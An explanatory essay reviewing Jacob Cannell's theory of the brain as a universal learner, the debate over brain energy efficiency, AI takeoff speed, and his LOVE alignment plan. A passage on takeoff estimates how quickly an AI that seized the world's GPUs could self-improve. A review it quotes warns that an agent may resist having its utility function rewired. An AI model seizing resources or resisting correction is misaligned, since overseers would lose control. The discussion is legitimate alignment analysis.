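# Jacob Cannell's view of the brain as a universal learning machine, and the alignment program built on it

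## Is the brain one general learning system, and will AI resemble it?

Jacob Cannell is a programmer and entrepreneur who founded and runs Vast.ai, a company that rents out computing power. He also writes about the brain and AI on LessWrong, an online forum about human rationality and the risks of advanced AI. His first posts, published between 2010 and 2015, included *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015), the essay that most of his later work builds on. He returned in late 2021 after a gap of several years and wrote at length about the efficiency of the brain, the arrival of human-level AI and ways to make it safe.

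Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. An agent's utility function scores how good outcomes are, and the agent acts to increase that score. Cannell treats alignment as a matter of degree, where one agent is aligned with others to the extent that it steers the world where they would steer it if they could.

Cannell argues in his posts that the brain is a general learner with very little built in, and that it runs close to the physical limits of ordinary computing. He concludes that engineers who want general intelligence at an affordable cost will end up building something like a brain. Since brains do come to care about other people, at least some of the time, he thinks the way to align such an AI is to find out how they do it and copy the mechanism. If the brain is instead a collection of special-purpose programs, there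 is much less reason to expect an AI to share them.

### The 2015 essay

Cannell defines a universal learning machine as a system that starts with a prior, an initial utility function and a general learning algorithm. The prior is a rough initial bias about which internal models or programs are worth trying. In an animal, the initial utility function is the reward system. The learning algorithm keeps rewriting the machine's own program as experience comes in. An infant machine contains little code besides the code for learning. Cannell traces the idea to the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle, who found that the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, has much the same structure everywhere.

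The rival view is evolved modularity, which the psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby made popular from around 1990. It holds that the mind consists of programs that evolved separately for tasks such as recognising faces, finding food, choosing mates and watching for predators. Cannell quotes a text that describes the mind as "a crowded zoo of evolved, domain-specific programs". Both sides accept some learning and some innate structure, so Cannell asks how much of the information in an adult's mental algorithms came from the genome and how much from experience. He answers that 99.999 percent of it is cultural, but gives no calculation for this figure.

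Cannell's argument starts from the genome's limited storage. In an animal with a thousand neurons or fewer, the genome can specify every connection. A human brain has about 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, but the human genome has only about as much room for instructions as the small animal's. It must therefore describe large modules and rules for growing them. The primary visual cortex has some 200 million neurons, but Cannell sees no reason to think it needs more genetic code than any other module, because it grows by repeating one simple pattern.

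In Cannell's sketch of the whole brain, the cortex is a set of general-purpose processors, and the thalamus beneath it relays signals. The hippocampus stores compressed descriptions of scenes, and remembering and imagining consist of expanding them. The amygdala and neighbouring regions estimate how good or bad things are, starting from crude innate estimates such as a newborn's sense of taste.

To explain how one set of processors can run so many different procedures, Cannell treats the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help select actions, as a router. If any of N modules can send its output to any other, there are N×N possible connections, and the router has a switch for each. The switch multiplies the signal by zero to block it or by one to let it pass. A control network receives a compressed summary of what the modules are doing, sets the switches, and learns from reward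 which settings work. With 100 modules there are 10,000 switches. If the controller linked every switch to every other, it would need N⁴ connections, or a hundred million, and Cannell puts the practical limit at about that size unless the wiring is sparse. By changing the switches in sequence, the router can combine modules into a mental program, such as holding one number in memory while fetching another to compare. Cannell said he did not know whether the basal ganglia do full N×N routing or something simpler.

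### Rewired ferrets and blind echolocators

The essay relies most on cases in which a region of cortex received input it does not normally get. In *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000) operated on ferrets one day after birth. They cut off the normal input to the auditory thalamus, the relay that feeds the auditory cortex, and removed a midbrain area that the eyes usually connect to. Fibres from the retina then grew into the auditory thalamus, so the auditory cortex developed with visual input. Six of the 17 ferrets in the study had this surgery.

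In the adult animals, cells in the rewired auditory cortex responded to stripes at a preferred angle, and their tuning was as sharp as that of cells in the primary visual cortex. But the map they formed was less orderly. In visual cortex, preferred angles rotate around points called pinwheel centres. The rewired cortex had 1.1 of these per square millimetre, compared with 4.5 in normal visual cortex, and its patches of cells with similar preferred angles were larger and less regular. Sur told MIT News that the rewired tissue had "less graceful organization". Cannell drew the bold conclusion that auditory cortex becomes visual cortex when it gets visual data, and suggested that crude surgery might explain the less orderly map. Sharma and colleagues took the same differences as a hint that there are limits to what incoming activity can reshape.

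The human evidence comes from people who navigate by clicking their tongues and listening for echoes. Thaler, Arnott and Goodale (2011), in *Neural Correlates of Natural Human Echolocation*, scanned two blind men who do this, one who lost his eyes at 13 months and one who lost his sight at 14 years. They recorded the clicks and echoes through microphones in the men's ears and played them back in the scanner, alongside versions with the same clicks and background noise but no echoes. The echoes produced extra activity in the calcarine cortex, the primary visual area in sighted people, but no detectable extra activity in auditory cortex. Two sighted men, who could not pick out any objects from the recordings, showed no difference between the two versions anywhere in the brain.

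The study had only two subjects. Blindness alone also makes visual cortex more responsive to sound, though the echo-free recordings largely address that concern. It is less clear what the region was doing. Thaler and colleagues thought it most plausible that auditory areas processed the sound first and that the calcarine cortex then did some spatial computation on the result. Norman and Thaler (2019), in *Retinotopic-like maps of spatial sound in primary ‘visual’ cortex*, found that this region in expert echolocators maps the positions of sounds much as a sighted person's maps positions in view. Both a general learner and a specialised spatial module with a new source of data would do that.

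Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, press that second reading across the whole literature. For them a region has reorganised only if it gets a new input, performs a computation that it did not perform before, and thereby makes a difference to behaviour. The ferrets come closest. In a follow-up study rewired animals learned to report flashes of light through the new pathway, and lost the ability when the experimenters destroyed the rewired patch. Makin and Krakauer answer that detecting a light is a generic task, and that auditory and visual cortex probably share a basic circuit which works on either kind of signal. (The ferrets could also tell stripes of different widths apart, less finely than normal ferrets, which is rather more than detection.)

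This weakens Cannell's view less than it first seems to, because a shared circuit that works on whatever input arrives is close to what he and Mountcastle had in mind. The claim that the cortex is a "universal" learner is harder to defend. Makin and Krakauer point out that nobody knows whether the experiment would have worked had the visual input gone to prefrontal cortex, which lacks the features that the primary sensory areas share. They also argue that if young cortex could take on any job, babies who have strokes around the time of birth should recover well, but most have lifelong impairments. When language does survive damage to the left hemisphere, it moves to the matching region on the right, which handles some language in healthy people anyway. In 2015, a commenter asked Cannell whether anyone had seen cortex rewired for a drastically different purpose, such as motor cortex receiving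 sensory input. He only vaguely remembered something like that.

Cannell's other line of evidence came from artificial networks. Many different learning algorithms, when trained on natural images, develop detectors for edges at particular angles, much like those in visual cortex. He called this a computational proof of the one-algorithm hypothesis. It does prove that a simple learner with the right data is enough to produce such features, but not that the brain gets them that way. Because so many algorithms produce these features, they are poor evidence about which algorithm the brain uses.

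### Objections, and what Cannell conceded

The most persistent critic in the comments, who wrote as V_V, first asked why the same functions sit in the same places in nearly everyone if cortex is general-purpose. Cannell answered that the visual area becomes visual because visual input arrives there, and that each function has a best location because long wires in a brain add delay and use energy. This answer works well for the senses but less well for the differences between left and right, which V_V also raised. The two halves of the brain are close to mirror images, yet most people have the same specialisations on the same side.

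V_V's next example was the newborn horse, which walks and runs within hours. Cannell replied that the brainstem holds a library of innate movement circuits, and that some species rely on them more than others. He cited cortex-removal experiments showing that rabbits depend on the cortex much less for movement than large primates do. V_V was justifiably unimpressed, because such experiments measure how much an animal uses its cortex but don't show how the cortex acquired its skills.

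V_V also objected that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, needed a million labelled sentences or days of continuous play to learn what people seem to pick up from far less. Cannell thought the comparison unfair, since a child who sits down at an Atari game has already learned to see and use their hands, while the program starts with nothing. His later estimates partly support V_V, though. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), he estimated that a person takes in the equivalent of about 10 billion tokens (word fragments) in a lifetime, that OpenAI's GPT-3 trained on about 50 times as much, and that GPT-4 may have trained on a thousand lifetimes' worth. He now described this as a choice between using computation to train a brain-sized model on one lifetime of experience and using it to train a model a hundred times smaller on far more.

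The evidence has moved in Cannell's favour on one objection. Modern networks learn by backpropagation, which calculates how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly, and in 2015 V_V could object that there was no clear sign of anything similar in the brain. O'Reilly argues in *This is how the Neocortex Learns* (2026) that the cortex approximates backpropagation by comparing its activity when it makes a prediction with its activity when the actual outcome arrives. The change between the two carries the error. In a laboratory preparation that O'Reilly cites, experimenters drove pairs of connected neurons for a fifth of a second. Connections strengthened when the firing rate rose from 25 to 50 pulses a second halfway through and weakened when it fell from 50 to 25. A steady 50 produced no net change, although the older rule that cells which fire together wire together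 predicts the most strengthening in that case. This is only one preparation, and O'Reilly is a long-standing advocate of the theory, but the theory offers a worked-out candidate for the mechanism that the 2015 essay lacked.

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller later asked whether this universal learner evolved with the first vertebrates, with primates, or with early humans, noting that bumblebees, with a million neurons, already learn from reward. He also asked how the theory accounts for sex differences and the onset of schizophrenia. Cannell answered that there is no threshold. He said the basic plan of brainstem, basal ganglia, thalamus and cortex is at least 500 million years old, and that learning matters more as brains grow and lives lengthen. He attributed inherited differences to the brain's hardware and initial architecture, which he had always counted as innate.

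This answer is consistent, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test. Cannell can attribute anything that turns out to be inborn to the architecture, the reward system or the library of simple circuits, and he had already told a commenter that "the brain is certainly not a pure ULM". The remaining claim is about how much of the brain's function is learned rather than inborn, which nobody has measured.

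### Byrnes's two-part brain

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, shares more of Cannell's picture than most critics do and offers the most useful way to divide it up. In *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety*, Byrnes (2022) proposes that each theory is right about a different part of the brain. He would look for large general learning algorithms in the cortex, hippocampus, amygdala, striatum, thalamus and cerebellum, and for many small components, each specified by the genome and serving a particular survival function, in the hypothalamus and brainstem.

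An essay in the magazine Asterisk offers some support for this. A 2023 survey of the mouse brain by Fei Chen and colleagues found that a disproportionate share of its distinct cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. We would expect evolution's specialized circuitry to be there if the rest of the brain mainly needs to be able to learn. The innate parts can also be very crude. Byrnes describes evidence that the human brainstem's face detector responds to three dark blobs in a rough triangle, a pattern that faces happen to fit.

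Cannell can accept nearly all of this, since his essay also describes the brainstem as mostly innate. But he expects the innate part to contain few separate drives, while Byrnes expects many. The number matters a good deal for any plan to copy those drives.

### From brains to AI

Even if the brain is mostly a general learner, AI might not resemble it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer whose warnings about AI Cannell has disputed for years, holds that the space of possible minds is enormous and that human minds occupy a tiny part of it, so two AI designs could differ from each other more than a person differs from a petunia. Byrnes calls this the "Giant Universe" school and contrasts it with the "Unique Solution" school, which includes Cannell and holds that there may be only one practical way to build something that learns, plans and invents.

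Byrnes points out that the two schools can both be right, because they are often talking about different things. A learning algorithm is a procedure, and a trained model is what that procedure produces from some data and some reward. Byrnes leans towards a unique solution for the algorithm and towards the giant universe for the model. He expects that one brain-like algorithm with a thousand different reward functions could yield a thousand wildly different sets of desires.

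There is some evidence that AI and the brain converge on similar algorithms. AI researchers developed temporal-difference learning, in which a system learns from changes in its own predictions of reward, and neuroscientists then found something that looks much like it in the brain. Byrnes notes that neural networks are weaker evidence because their inventors took the idea from neuroscience. He also gives the example of the fast Fourier transform, a method for splitting a signal into its frequencies in about n log n steps, which several people invented more or less independently. But repeated invention shows that a solution is easy to find, not that it is the best one, and nobody has proved that the Fourier transform needs as many as n log n steps. Cannell's main reason for expecting convergence is that brains are near the limits of efficiency. Byrnes does not follow the inference. He asks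 why a wildly different algorithm could not approach the same limits, and it is hard to see an answer.

Cannell has a second argument, based on training data rather than the algorithm. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* he compares the training of language models to distillation, in which engineers train one network on the inputs and outputs of another until it behaves like the original. He argues that the internet is a vast record of the output of human minds, so a network trained on it partly copies those minds, however many other kinds of mind are possible. He counts it as a successful prediction that language models write poems, respond to flattery and priming, and struggle to multiply large numbers, as people do.

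The prediction was good, and better than any the petunia comparison would have suggested, but it supports less than Cannell wants. A network that imitates people will reproduce their biases whether those people learned them or were born with them, so human-like biases in a language model cannot settle whether the brain is a universal learner or a set of evolved modules. They also don't show that the network learns as a brain does. The trouble with multiplication was a limitation of the models of 2023, and their successors prove new theorems.

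The evidence on design is mixed. Language models use the transformer, a type of network that takes little from the brain, as the Asterisk essay notes. In 2022 Cannell doubted that transformers "in current form" would reach AGI, and he later wrote that GPT-4 still lacked the components that intelligent brains use for planning and search. Byrnes went further, predicting that language models would not reach AGI and that researchers would converge on systems that learn continuously from reward and plan with an internal model of the world. The reasoning models that followed kept the transformer, but their makers added large amounts of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and reward strengthens whatever worked. They also had the models write out long chains of thought before answering. By late 2026 such systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person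 a day or more. This makes Byrnes's forecast look weaker. Cannell's still holds because he limited it to transformers "in current form", and reward and planning are among the things he said were missing.

Those additions also weaken the distillation argument, though. A model that has only imitated human text starts out near human minds, but further training on a reward its developers choose moves it towards whatever that reward measures. Byrnes expects different reward functions to produce very different sets of goals in this kind of training.

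## Is the brain close to the physical limits of computing?

Cannell's claim that the brain is near the best ordinary computing hardware can do also shapes his view of how fast AI will improve. Yudkowsky has warned for years of a fast takeoff, or "foom", in which an AI of roughly human ability improves itself to vastly superhuman ability within hours or days. The likelihood of this depends partly on how much better than the brain a computer can be. In late 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit for its temperature, since neurons must pump thousands of ions in and out of each stretch of fibre before they can fire again.

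Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* (2022) estimates that the brain is roughly a factor of ten from the physical limits for a machine of its size. If the gap is much larger, as Yudkowsky believes, chips could keep improving for perhaps two decades after they match the brain, and an AI that designs chips might make those improvements much sooner. On Cannell's estimate, most of the possible improvement will already have happened by the time chips match the brain, so something other than better chips would have to drive a takeoff.

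### What a bit costs

The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing a bit of information must give off heat. Physics conserves information, so an erased bit passes into the random motion of the surroundings. This takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature that is about 0.018 electronvolts (eV). An electronvolt is the energy an electron gains in crossing one volt.

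A bit held by so little energy is useless, because random thermal motion flips it about half the time. With a barrier of energy E the chance of an error is roughly e^(−E/kT), which is one in 50 at 0.1 eV and one in 10¹⁷ at 1 eV. Cannell therefore takes 0.1 eV as the price of an unreliable bit and 1 eV as the price of a reliable one. (He gives an error rate of one in 10²⁵ for 1 eV. That would really take about 1.5 eV, but the difference is too small to matter here.)

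He then estimates the least power that the brain's wiring could use. He treats a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long. Each tile copies its bit to the next and then erases it, so a reliable signal takes 1 eV per bit per nanometre. The brain has roughly 10⁹ metres of wiring, or 10¹⁸ nanometres, and each fibre carries about 10 bits a second on average. One eV is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, so the total is 10 × 10¹⁸ × 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹, or about 1.6 watts. At 0.1 eV per bit per nanometre, the total is 0.16 watts.

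Synapses, the junctions between neurons, are the other large use of energy. When a signal arrives, a synapse in effect multiplies it by a stored connection strength. The result is analog, and its size depends on how many charged particles cross the synapse. Random variation in a count of N particles is about √N, so N particles can represent about √N distinguishable levels, and b bits of precision need 2²ᵇ particles. Eight bits need 65,536, which Cannell rounds to 100,000. At 0.1 eV per particle, one multiplication with 65,536 particles takes about 6,600 eV, or 10⁻¹⁵ joules. The brain has about 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses, each active once every two seconds on average, and Cannell counts up to ten operations each time. That gives 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations a second, which use 0.1 to 1 watt.

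Wiring and synapses together need between 0.3 and 2.6 watts, and Cannell puts the brain's power use at 10 watts, which is between 4 and 40 times as much. The arithmetic holds up, but its least certain number is the eight bits of precision. Each bit multiplies the energy by four, and the hippocampal synapses in the measurements Cannell cites had about five bits, which would need 1/64 as much energy as eight. He replies that the most precise synapses account for most of the total energy, and that artificial networks need five to eight bits per connection to learn well. That is a reasonable guess about what a brain needs, but it doesn't follow from physics.

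### Size, heat, speed and data

Cannell estimates that the brain is 10 to 100 times wider than its components require, and suggests that cooling is part of the reason. He divides the brain's power, 10 watts, by a surface area of 0.01 square metres and applies the Stefan–Boltzmann law, which gives the temperature of an object that loses heat only by radiating it. The resulting temperature is at or near the boiling point of blood, and a brain a tenth as wide would reach about 1,200 kelvin.

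Critics objected that neither brains nor chips cool by radiation. Blood carries heat out of the brain, and a fan or liquid carries it away from a chip. One reader calculated that water flowing fast through a pipe a tenth of a metre square could remove 400 megawatts. Cannell said the temperatures only showed what would happen without active cooling, and that this was not one of his core claims. The surface figure is also wrong. At the brain's volume of 1,000 cubic centimetres, even a sphere, the shape with the least surface, has an area of nearly 0.05 square metres. With that area, the formula puts the uncooled brain well below freezing.

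The argument about speed is much better. Neurons fire at most about a thousand times a second, and their signals travel at up to 100 metres a second. Both speeds are around a million times slower than in a computer. Cannell thinks brains evolved to be slow because it saves energy. A machine with the brain's design would use 10 kilowatts if it ran a thousand times faster, and 10 megawatts if it ran a million times faster.

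The brain also keeps its memory where it computes. A graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI, stores connection strengths in separate memory about three centimetres away. Cannell estimates that fetching the 10¹⁵ bits of a brain-sized network over that distance takes about 3,000 joules, so a hundred steps a second would need 300 kilowatts. A synapse both stores its strength and does the multiplication, so the brain only has to send out the neurons' signals, which are some 10,000 times fewer than the connections. GPUs reduce the problem by running many copies of a network at once, so that each fetch serves all of them. This is the post's best argument for brain-like hardware, and it would hold even if the brain were far from any physical limit.

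Cannell claimed that AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, matched human champions at Go after about 40,000 games, as many as a professional plays in ten years. He based this on 100,000 training updates of 4,000 positions each, which he mistakenly totaled as 4 million positions instead of 400 million. A year later, in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023), he wrote that AlphaZero had trained on far more games than any human expert plays. The correction helps his wider case because it makes the brain look better at learning from limited experience.

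### The missing word "conventional"

In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), the LessWrong user DaemonicSigil disputed Cannell's energy calculation. Holding a bit securely may take 1 eV, DaemonicSigil wrote, but a computer can recover most of that energy when it erases the bit. The laws of physics require it to lose only 0.018 eV, however reliable the bit was. DaemonicSigil added that a designer doesn't have to multiply in analog. Two 8-bit numbers contain 16 bits, and erasing them takes about 0.32 eV, compared with the thousands in Cannell's estimate. Moving a bit has no minimum energy requirement either, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

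Cannell answered that all this describes reversible computers, which avoid erasing information and recover the energy that represents it. Brains and present-day chips are irreversible and lose all of that energy. He had mentioned reversible computing in the original post, and he said that hardly anyone works on it and that it may never be practical at room temperature. But a limit that depends on what engineers can build is much weaker than one set by thermodynamics, and DaemonicSigil pointed out that superconducting wires already work at the temperature of liquid nitrogen. Cannell agreed that he had sometimes left out a qualifier and should have written "limits for conventional computation."

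With the word restored, the two sides' numbers are compatible. Ten watts spread over 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations a second is between 60,000 and 600,000 eV per operation. That is 10 to 100 times Cannell's minimum for an analog multiplication and 200,000 to 2 million times DaemonicSigil's minimum for a digital one. Yudkowsky's figure of half a million falls within the second range.

Cannell argues that Yudkowsky must have meant conventional machines, because Yudkowsky blamed the brain's waste on pumping ions, which would be irrelevant in a comparison with an exotic superconducting computer. A brain a million times more efficient would also have to read a connection strength, multiply by it and update it for about 1 eV, which no conventional design could do. This is a fair reading of Yudkowsky, and it fits the scenario Cannell most wants to rule out, in which an AI transforms itself overnight on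 existing chips. But it doesn't cover what an AI could build with a few years and a research budget.

### The prize contest

*$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* (2023) invited readers to test the technical claims in Cannell's post. The prize's organiser had been impressed by the post and puzzled that so few people discussed it.

One commenter asked how a synapse could be near the physical limit when it releases about 10,000 molecules to transmit a single spike and then has to pump them all back. Cannell replied that the synapse does much more than transmit one bit, since it also stores a strength, multiplies by it and adjusts it. The commenter still doubted that this required 10,000 molecules. By the square-root rule, that many molecules give between six and seven bits of precision, so they are not simply redundant. They do look wasteful compared with an ideal digital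 circuit, which relates to Cannell's disagreement with DaemonicSigil.

The treatment of wires was the weaker half of the calculation. Byrnes rejected the model of a wire as a chain of tiles copying bits. If the voltage at one end of a 0.1 mm wire rises over 0.1 nanoseconds, the voltage along the whole wire rises with it. Neighbouring stretches therefore never hold different bits, and no bits are copied or erased along the wire.

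Another participant, spxtr, gave a counterexample from a cable maker's data sheet. When one watt is sent into 100 metres of rigid coaxial cable, about nine-tenths of it turns into heat. The cable could carry up to 160 billion bits a second, so the loss is about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules). Cannell's lower bound was about 10. He had already allowed that thick, well-insulated cables do better, but said they take up too much room to be useful inside a chip or a brain, which is true but is an engineering constraint. The standard formula for charging a wire gives about 65 femtojoules per millimetre at one volt, close to what Cannell predicted and to what real chips use. But the energy is proportional to the square of the voltage, so at a tenth of a volt the formula gives 0.65, well under Cannell's bound.

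According to *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023), Byrnes, DaemonicSigil, spxtr and Ege Erdil each won $150, some of it Cannell's own money. The organiser awarded the prizes for new and substantive arguments and did not rule on who was right. But he had gone from "very sympathetic" to "much more skeptical" and thought the tile model was probably invalid. He still found many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs sensible.

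A comment on the award post raised a problem with counting the brain's operations that better physics would not fix. Engineers can measure how many multiplications a chip performs because numbers go in and answers come out. A "synaptic operation" has no such outward result. Counting synaptic operations may show how much computing is enough to imitate a brain, but it can't show the minimum needed to think as well as one.

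### Does efficiency decide the takeoff?

Even if conventional hardware can't beat the brain by much per watt, AI developers may not care. Vaniver, commenting on *Brain Efficiency*, compared brains with birds, which travel many miles per calorie. A jet burns far more fuel but is still the better way to get from New York to London. Cannell himself estimated that 1,000 GPUs, with the right software, could run 1,000 brain-sized agents for about $2,000 each per year in power and cooling. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, replied that this is a trivial cost for an AGI. He said energy efficiency mattered about as much as "cheese efficiency": an AI that consumed enough cheese would also be impractical, but nobody needs to plan for that. Byrnes compared the cost of electricity with wages. A server drawing a thousand times the brain's power would use a dollar or two of electricity an hour, less than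 the minimum wage where he lives.

Cannell conceded the point for early AGI but not for superintelligence. He calculated that the world's entire power output would run only 250 million AGIs at 20 kilowatts each. That limit does not seem reassuring. Byrnes thought 5,000 brains' worth of computing would be plenty for a takeover, since Hitler and Stalin each had only one brain.

In the comments on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, habryka asked why a superintelligence would not simply build a brain the size of a factory. Cannell replied that a typical power station could run about a million GPUs, but that Nvidia made fewer than 100,000 top-end ones a year and a data centre that size would cost over $100 billion. The obstacle was now money and manufacturing, as habryka noted, and had little to do with energy. Such obstacles cause delay, but they shrink as the industry grows, and AI companies have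 since begun to build data centres on roughly that scale.

Cannell makes this case more carefully in *Doom from Foom #2*. He estimates that training a human-level AI takes between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and that each further level of ability takes about ten times more. In 2023 there were at most a million high-end GPUs in the world, which could together perform about 10²⁶ operations a day. If human-level training takes 10²⁶ operations, an AI that seized all of them would need more than a week to advance one level beyond human. If it takes 10²⁴, the AI could advance two levels in a day and a half. Cannell adds that no AI would get hold of every GPU, and that training across scattered machines might be 10 to 100 times less efficient. This is a good argument against a takeoff in hours that depends on repeated full-scale training, but a much weaker one against a takeoff that takes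 months. The number of GPUs has also grown a great deal since he made it.

All of this assumes that the AI can't find much better software, and Cannell admits his case for that is "softer and less quantitative". He argues that evolution shaped the brain's algorithms together with its hardware and would have made both efficient. His example is vision. People recognise objects within a tenth of a second to a second, which allows about a dozen to a hundred steps from one group of neurons to the next, and few designs could use fewer. But Byrnes observed that neurons are too slow to run any algorithm that needs a thousand steps in sequence, so evolution could never have found one, however good, even though a computer could run it easily.

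Other critics cited people like Einstein and John von Neumann, whose brains used about as much energy as anyone else's. Cannell thinks their admirers exaggerate the gap, and that if the brain's design allowed minds ten times better than von Neumann's, a few should have existed by now. That is evidence about the limits of human brains, which is not quite what the critics were asking about. In a footnote, he says he has found room for "perhaps a few OOM improvement here or there" in AI software (an OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten). He thinks developers will use up much of that improvement just to reach powerful AGI. If they don't, a few factors of ten in software would be enough for a serious takeoff on existing chips.

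### The forecasts so far

In October 2022 Cannell put the chance of AGI by 2032 at about 75 percent. *Biological Anchors*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the best-known estimate of the time, in which the researcher Ajeya Cotra gave a 10 percent chance of "transformative AI" by 2031 and a 50 percent chance by 2052. The two terms don't mean quite the same thing, but Cannell's timing looks much better in late 2026, when AI systems write most of the code at the leading AI companies. Yudkowsky also expected AI sooner than Cotra did, so the timing is only weak evidence for Cannell's views over his.

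The forecast about computing power is harder to judge. Cannell expected AGI to take about as much computation to train as GPT-4, an amount he estimated at roughly 10²⁵ operations. GPT-4 was not AGI, and the much stronger models of 2026 came after over three more years of work on hardware, algorithms and training methods. This doesn't rule out his forecast, because he gave a range of 10²⁴ to 10²⁶, but a range that wide leaves most questions about the speed of a takeoff unanswered.

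Cannell predicted that AI takeoff would be mostly smooth but accelerating, with a singularity, the point where the growth curve goes to infinity, around 2048. No AI has gone from human level to vastly superhuman within days, and progress has come through a series of models and very large investments, as he expected. But AI now does a growing share of the research that produces the next models. One commenter on *Doom from Foom #2* expected people and AI systems working together at this stage to achieve a roughly hundredfold improvement from software within six to twelve months. That would be far slower than the foom Cannell set out to refute, and his calculations about wires and synapses don't rule it out.

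## Can an AI come to care about others the way people do?

Cannell set out his alignment plan in *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022). LOVE stands for "Learning Other's Values or Empowerment", and the aim is an AI that learns what other agents want and comes to want it for them. Cannell calls perfect alignment a fool's errand and would settle for an AI as altruistic as the most altruistic people.

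Caring about others depends partly on learning what they want, and Cannell expects an AI to learn this without special design. An agent that grows up among others has to predict what they will do, and it must work out what they want to predict them well. Language models support his view so far, since they learn a great deal about human wishes by being trained to predict text.

An agent can understand what people want without caring about them, as a con artist does. To get an agent that cares, Cannell would replace its own utility function with a weighted average of the utility functions it attributes to others. Altruistic agents would get more weight, and perhaps also those it understands best. This would be a small change in a hand-written program. It is harder in a network that learns, because the designer has to connect the agent's motivation to the neurons that represent other people's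 wishes. Those neurons don't exist until the agent has been learning for some time, and nobody can predict where among billions they will end up.

### Correlation-guided proxy matching

Cannell thinks the same problem arose as soon as evolution relied on learning. His proposed solution, correlation-guided proxy matching, involves an "oldbrain" and a "newbrain", which roughly correspond to the innate and learning parts in Byrnes's division of the brain.

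Faces are the simplest example. The genome can't specify which cortical neurons will one day recognise a baby's mother, but it can build a crude three-blob face detector in the oldbrain. In a baby's surroundings, most things that trigger this detector are faces. Meanwhile, the newbrain learns from what the baby sees and develops its own face neurons, which tend to fire at the same time as the detector. The brain uses that correlation to identify these neurons and link them to whatever innate responses the detector served. Those responses then follow the learned concept, which can tell one face from another and keeps improving. The detector can be crude as long as it matches faces better than it matches anything else.

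There is decent evidence for the first half of this account. *Innate face-selectivity in the brain of young domestic chicks* (Kobylkov, Rosa-Salva and colleagues, 2024) reports face-selective neurons in young chicks. According to Neuroscience News' *Innate Brain Mechanism for Face Recognition Discovered*, the researchers think these neurons draw a chick's attention to face-like patterns so that it can then learn its mother's features. The second half, in which an old circuit gets linked to its learned counterpart elsewhere in the brain, is more speculative. *Learning Innate Face Preferences* proposes that inborn and learned preferences can share the same visual areas. If they do, there may be no separate counterpart to find.

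Cannell cites misdirected imprinting as the failure his theory predicts. A newly hatched gosling attaches to a large moving thing it sees early in life. This is nearly always its mother, but a gosling that sees a person instead may follow the person. The attachment has to form during a limited window, and it goes wrong if the animal's early experience is too unusual.

Cannell explains empathy in the same way. People give away their emotions through facial expressions, tone of voice, pupil size and blinking, and simple innate circuits can detect these signs. The signs then help the brain find its learned concept of another person's distress. Since the brain uses the same concept when it imagines the future, a person can feel bad about distress that a plan would cause. He suspects that anger works similarly and misfires when people get angry at objects.

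An engineer could copy all these detectors, but Cannell proposes a shortcut. Researchers would first train an agent in a virtual world. They would then use interpretability tools, which examine what a network's internal parts represent, to find the circuit that models other agents' wishes. They would extract and trim that circuit, then build it into the next agent as its proxy. The second agent would still learn its own, richer model of others, and the installed circuit would find that model by correlation. Evolution couldn't take this shortcut because it had no way to copy a learned circuit from one brain to another.

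The shortcut depends on researchers picking the right circuit. What people want, what they say they want and what they would reward usually go together in training, so a proxy could match any of the three. Byrnes thinks the idea is worth trying but would like a positive reason to expect it to work. *Blog post review*, an independent assessment of Cannell's essay, warns that the agent's utility function may not be a cleanly separate part that developers can rewire, and that an agent may resist the change if they wait too long.

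### How many drives are there to copy?

Byrnes also favours something like proxy matching, but expects the innate part to be much harder to reproduce. In *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety* he guesses that Cannell has about five innate social reactions in mind, whereas Byrnes expects something like 30. He also considers the existing neuroscience of morality and social behaviour "all kinda garbage" for this purpose. Cannell replied that the literature should help about as much as it helped deep learning, and that finding, testing and improving these mechanisms is much of the research project. This is a significant concession, because it means that a large, central part of the design is still missing.

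In a comment on Cannell's next essay, *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), Byrnes gave an example of what could go wrong. Suppose a person feels bad on learning that someone else is helpless. The person could end the bad feeling by helping, but also by not thinking about the other person or by deciding that the other person doesn't count, and people do all three. A designer who copied this feeling into an AI would still have to make the AI reliably respond by helping.

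### Did evolution solve alignment?

Cannell is confident that an AI can come to care about others partly because evolution produced animals that do. He says in the LOVE essay that evolution "approximately solved" alignment on two levels. It kept intelligent animals reproducing even though they also pursue food, wealth and status, and it gave them enough empathy to look after their kin.

He defended the first of these claims in *Evolution Solved Alignment* (2023), which answers an argument by Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher. Soares compares evolution to an engineer who trained apes to spread their genes. When the apes became clever enough to understand this goal, they didn't adopt it, and they invented condoms. By analogy, an AI might stop behaving well as its abilities rapidly increase. Cannell says this overlooks how successfully humans have reproduced, since they outnumber a typical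 species of great ape by more than 10,000 to one. He also argues that if intelligence tended to break the link with reproduction, we would expect to find the ruins of earlier clever species that stopped having children, and we don't.

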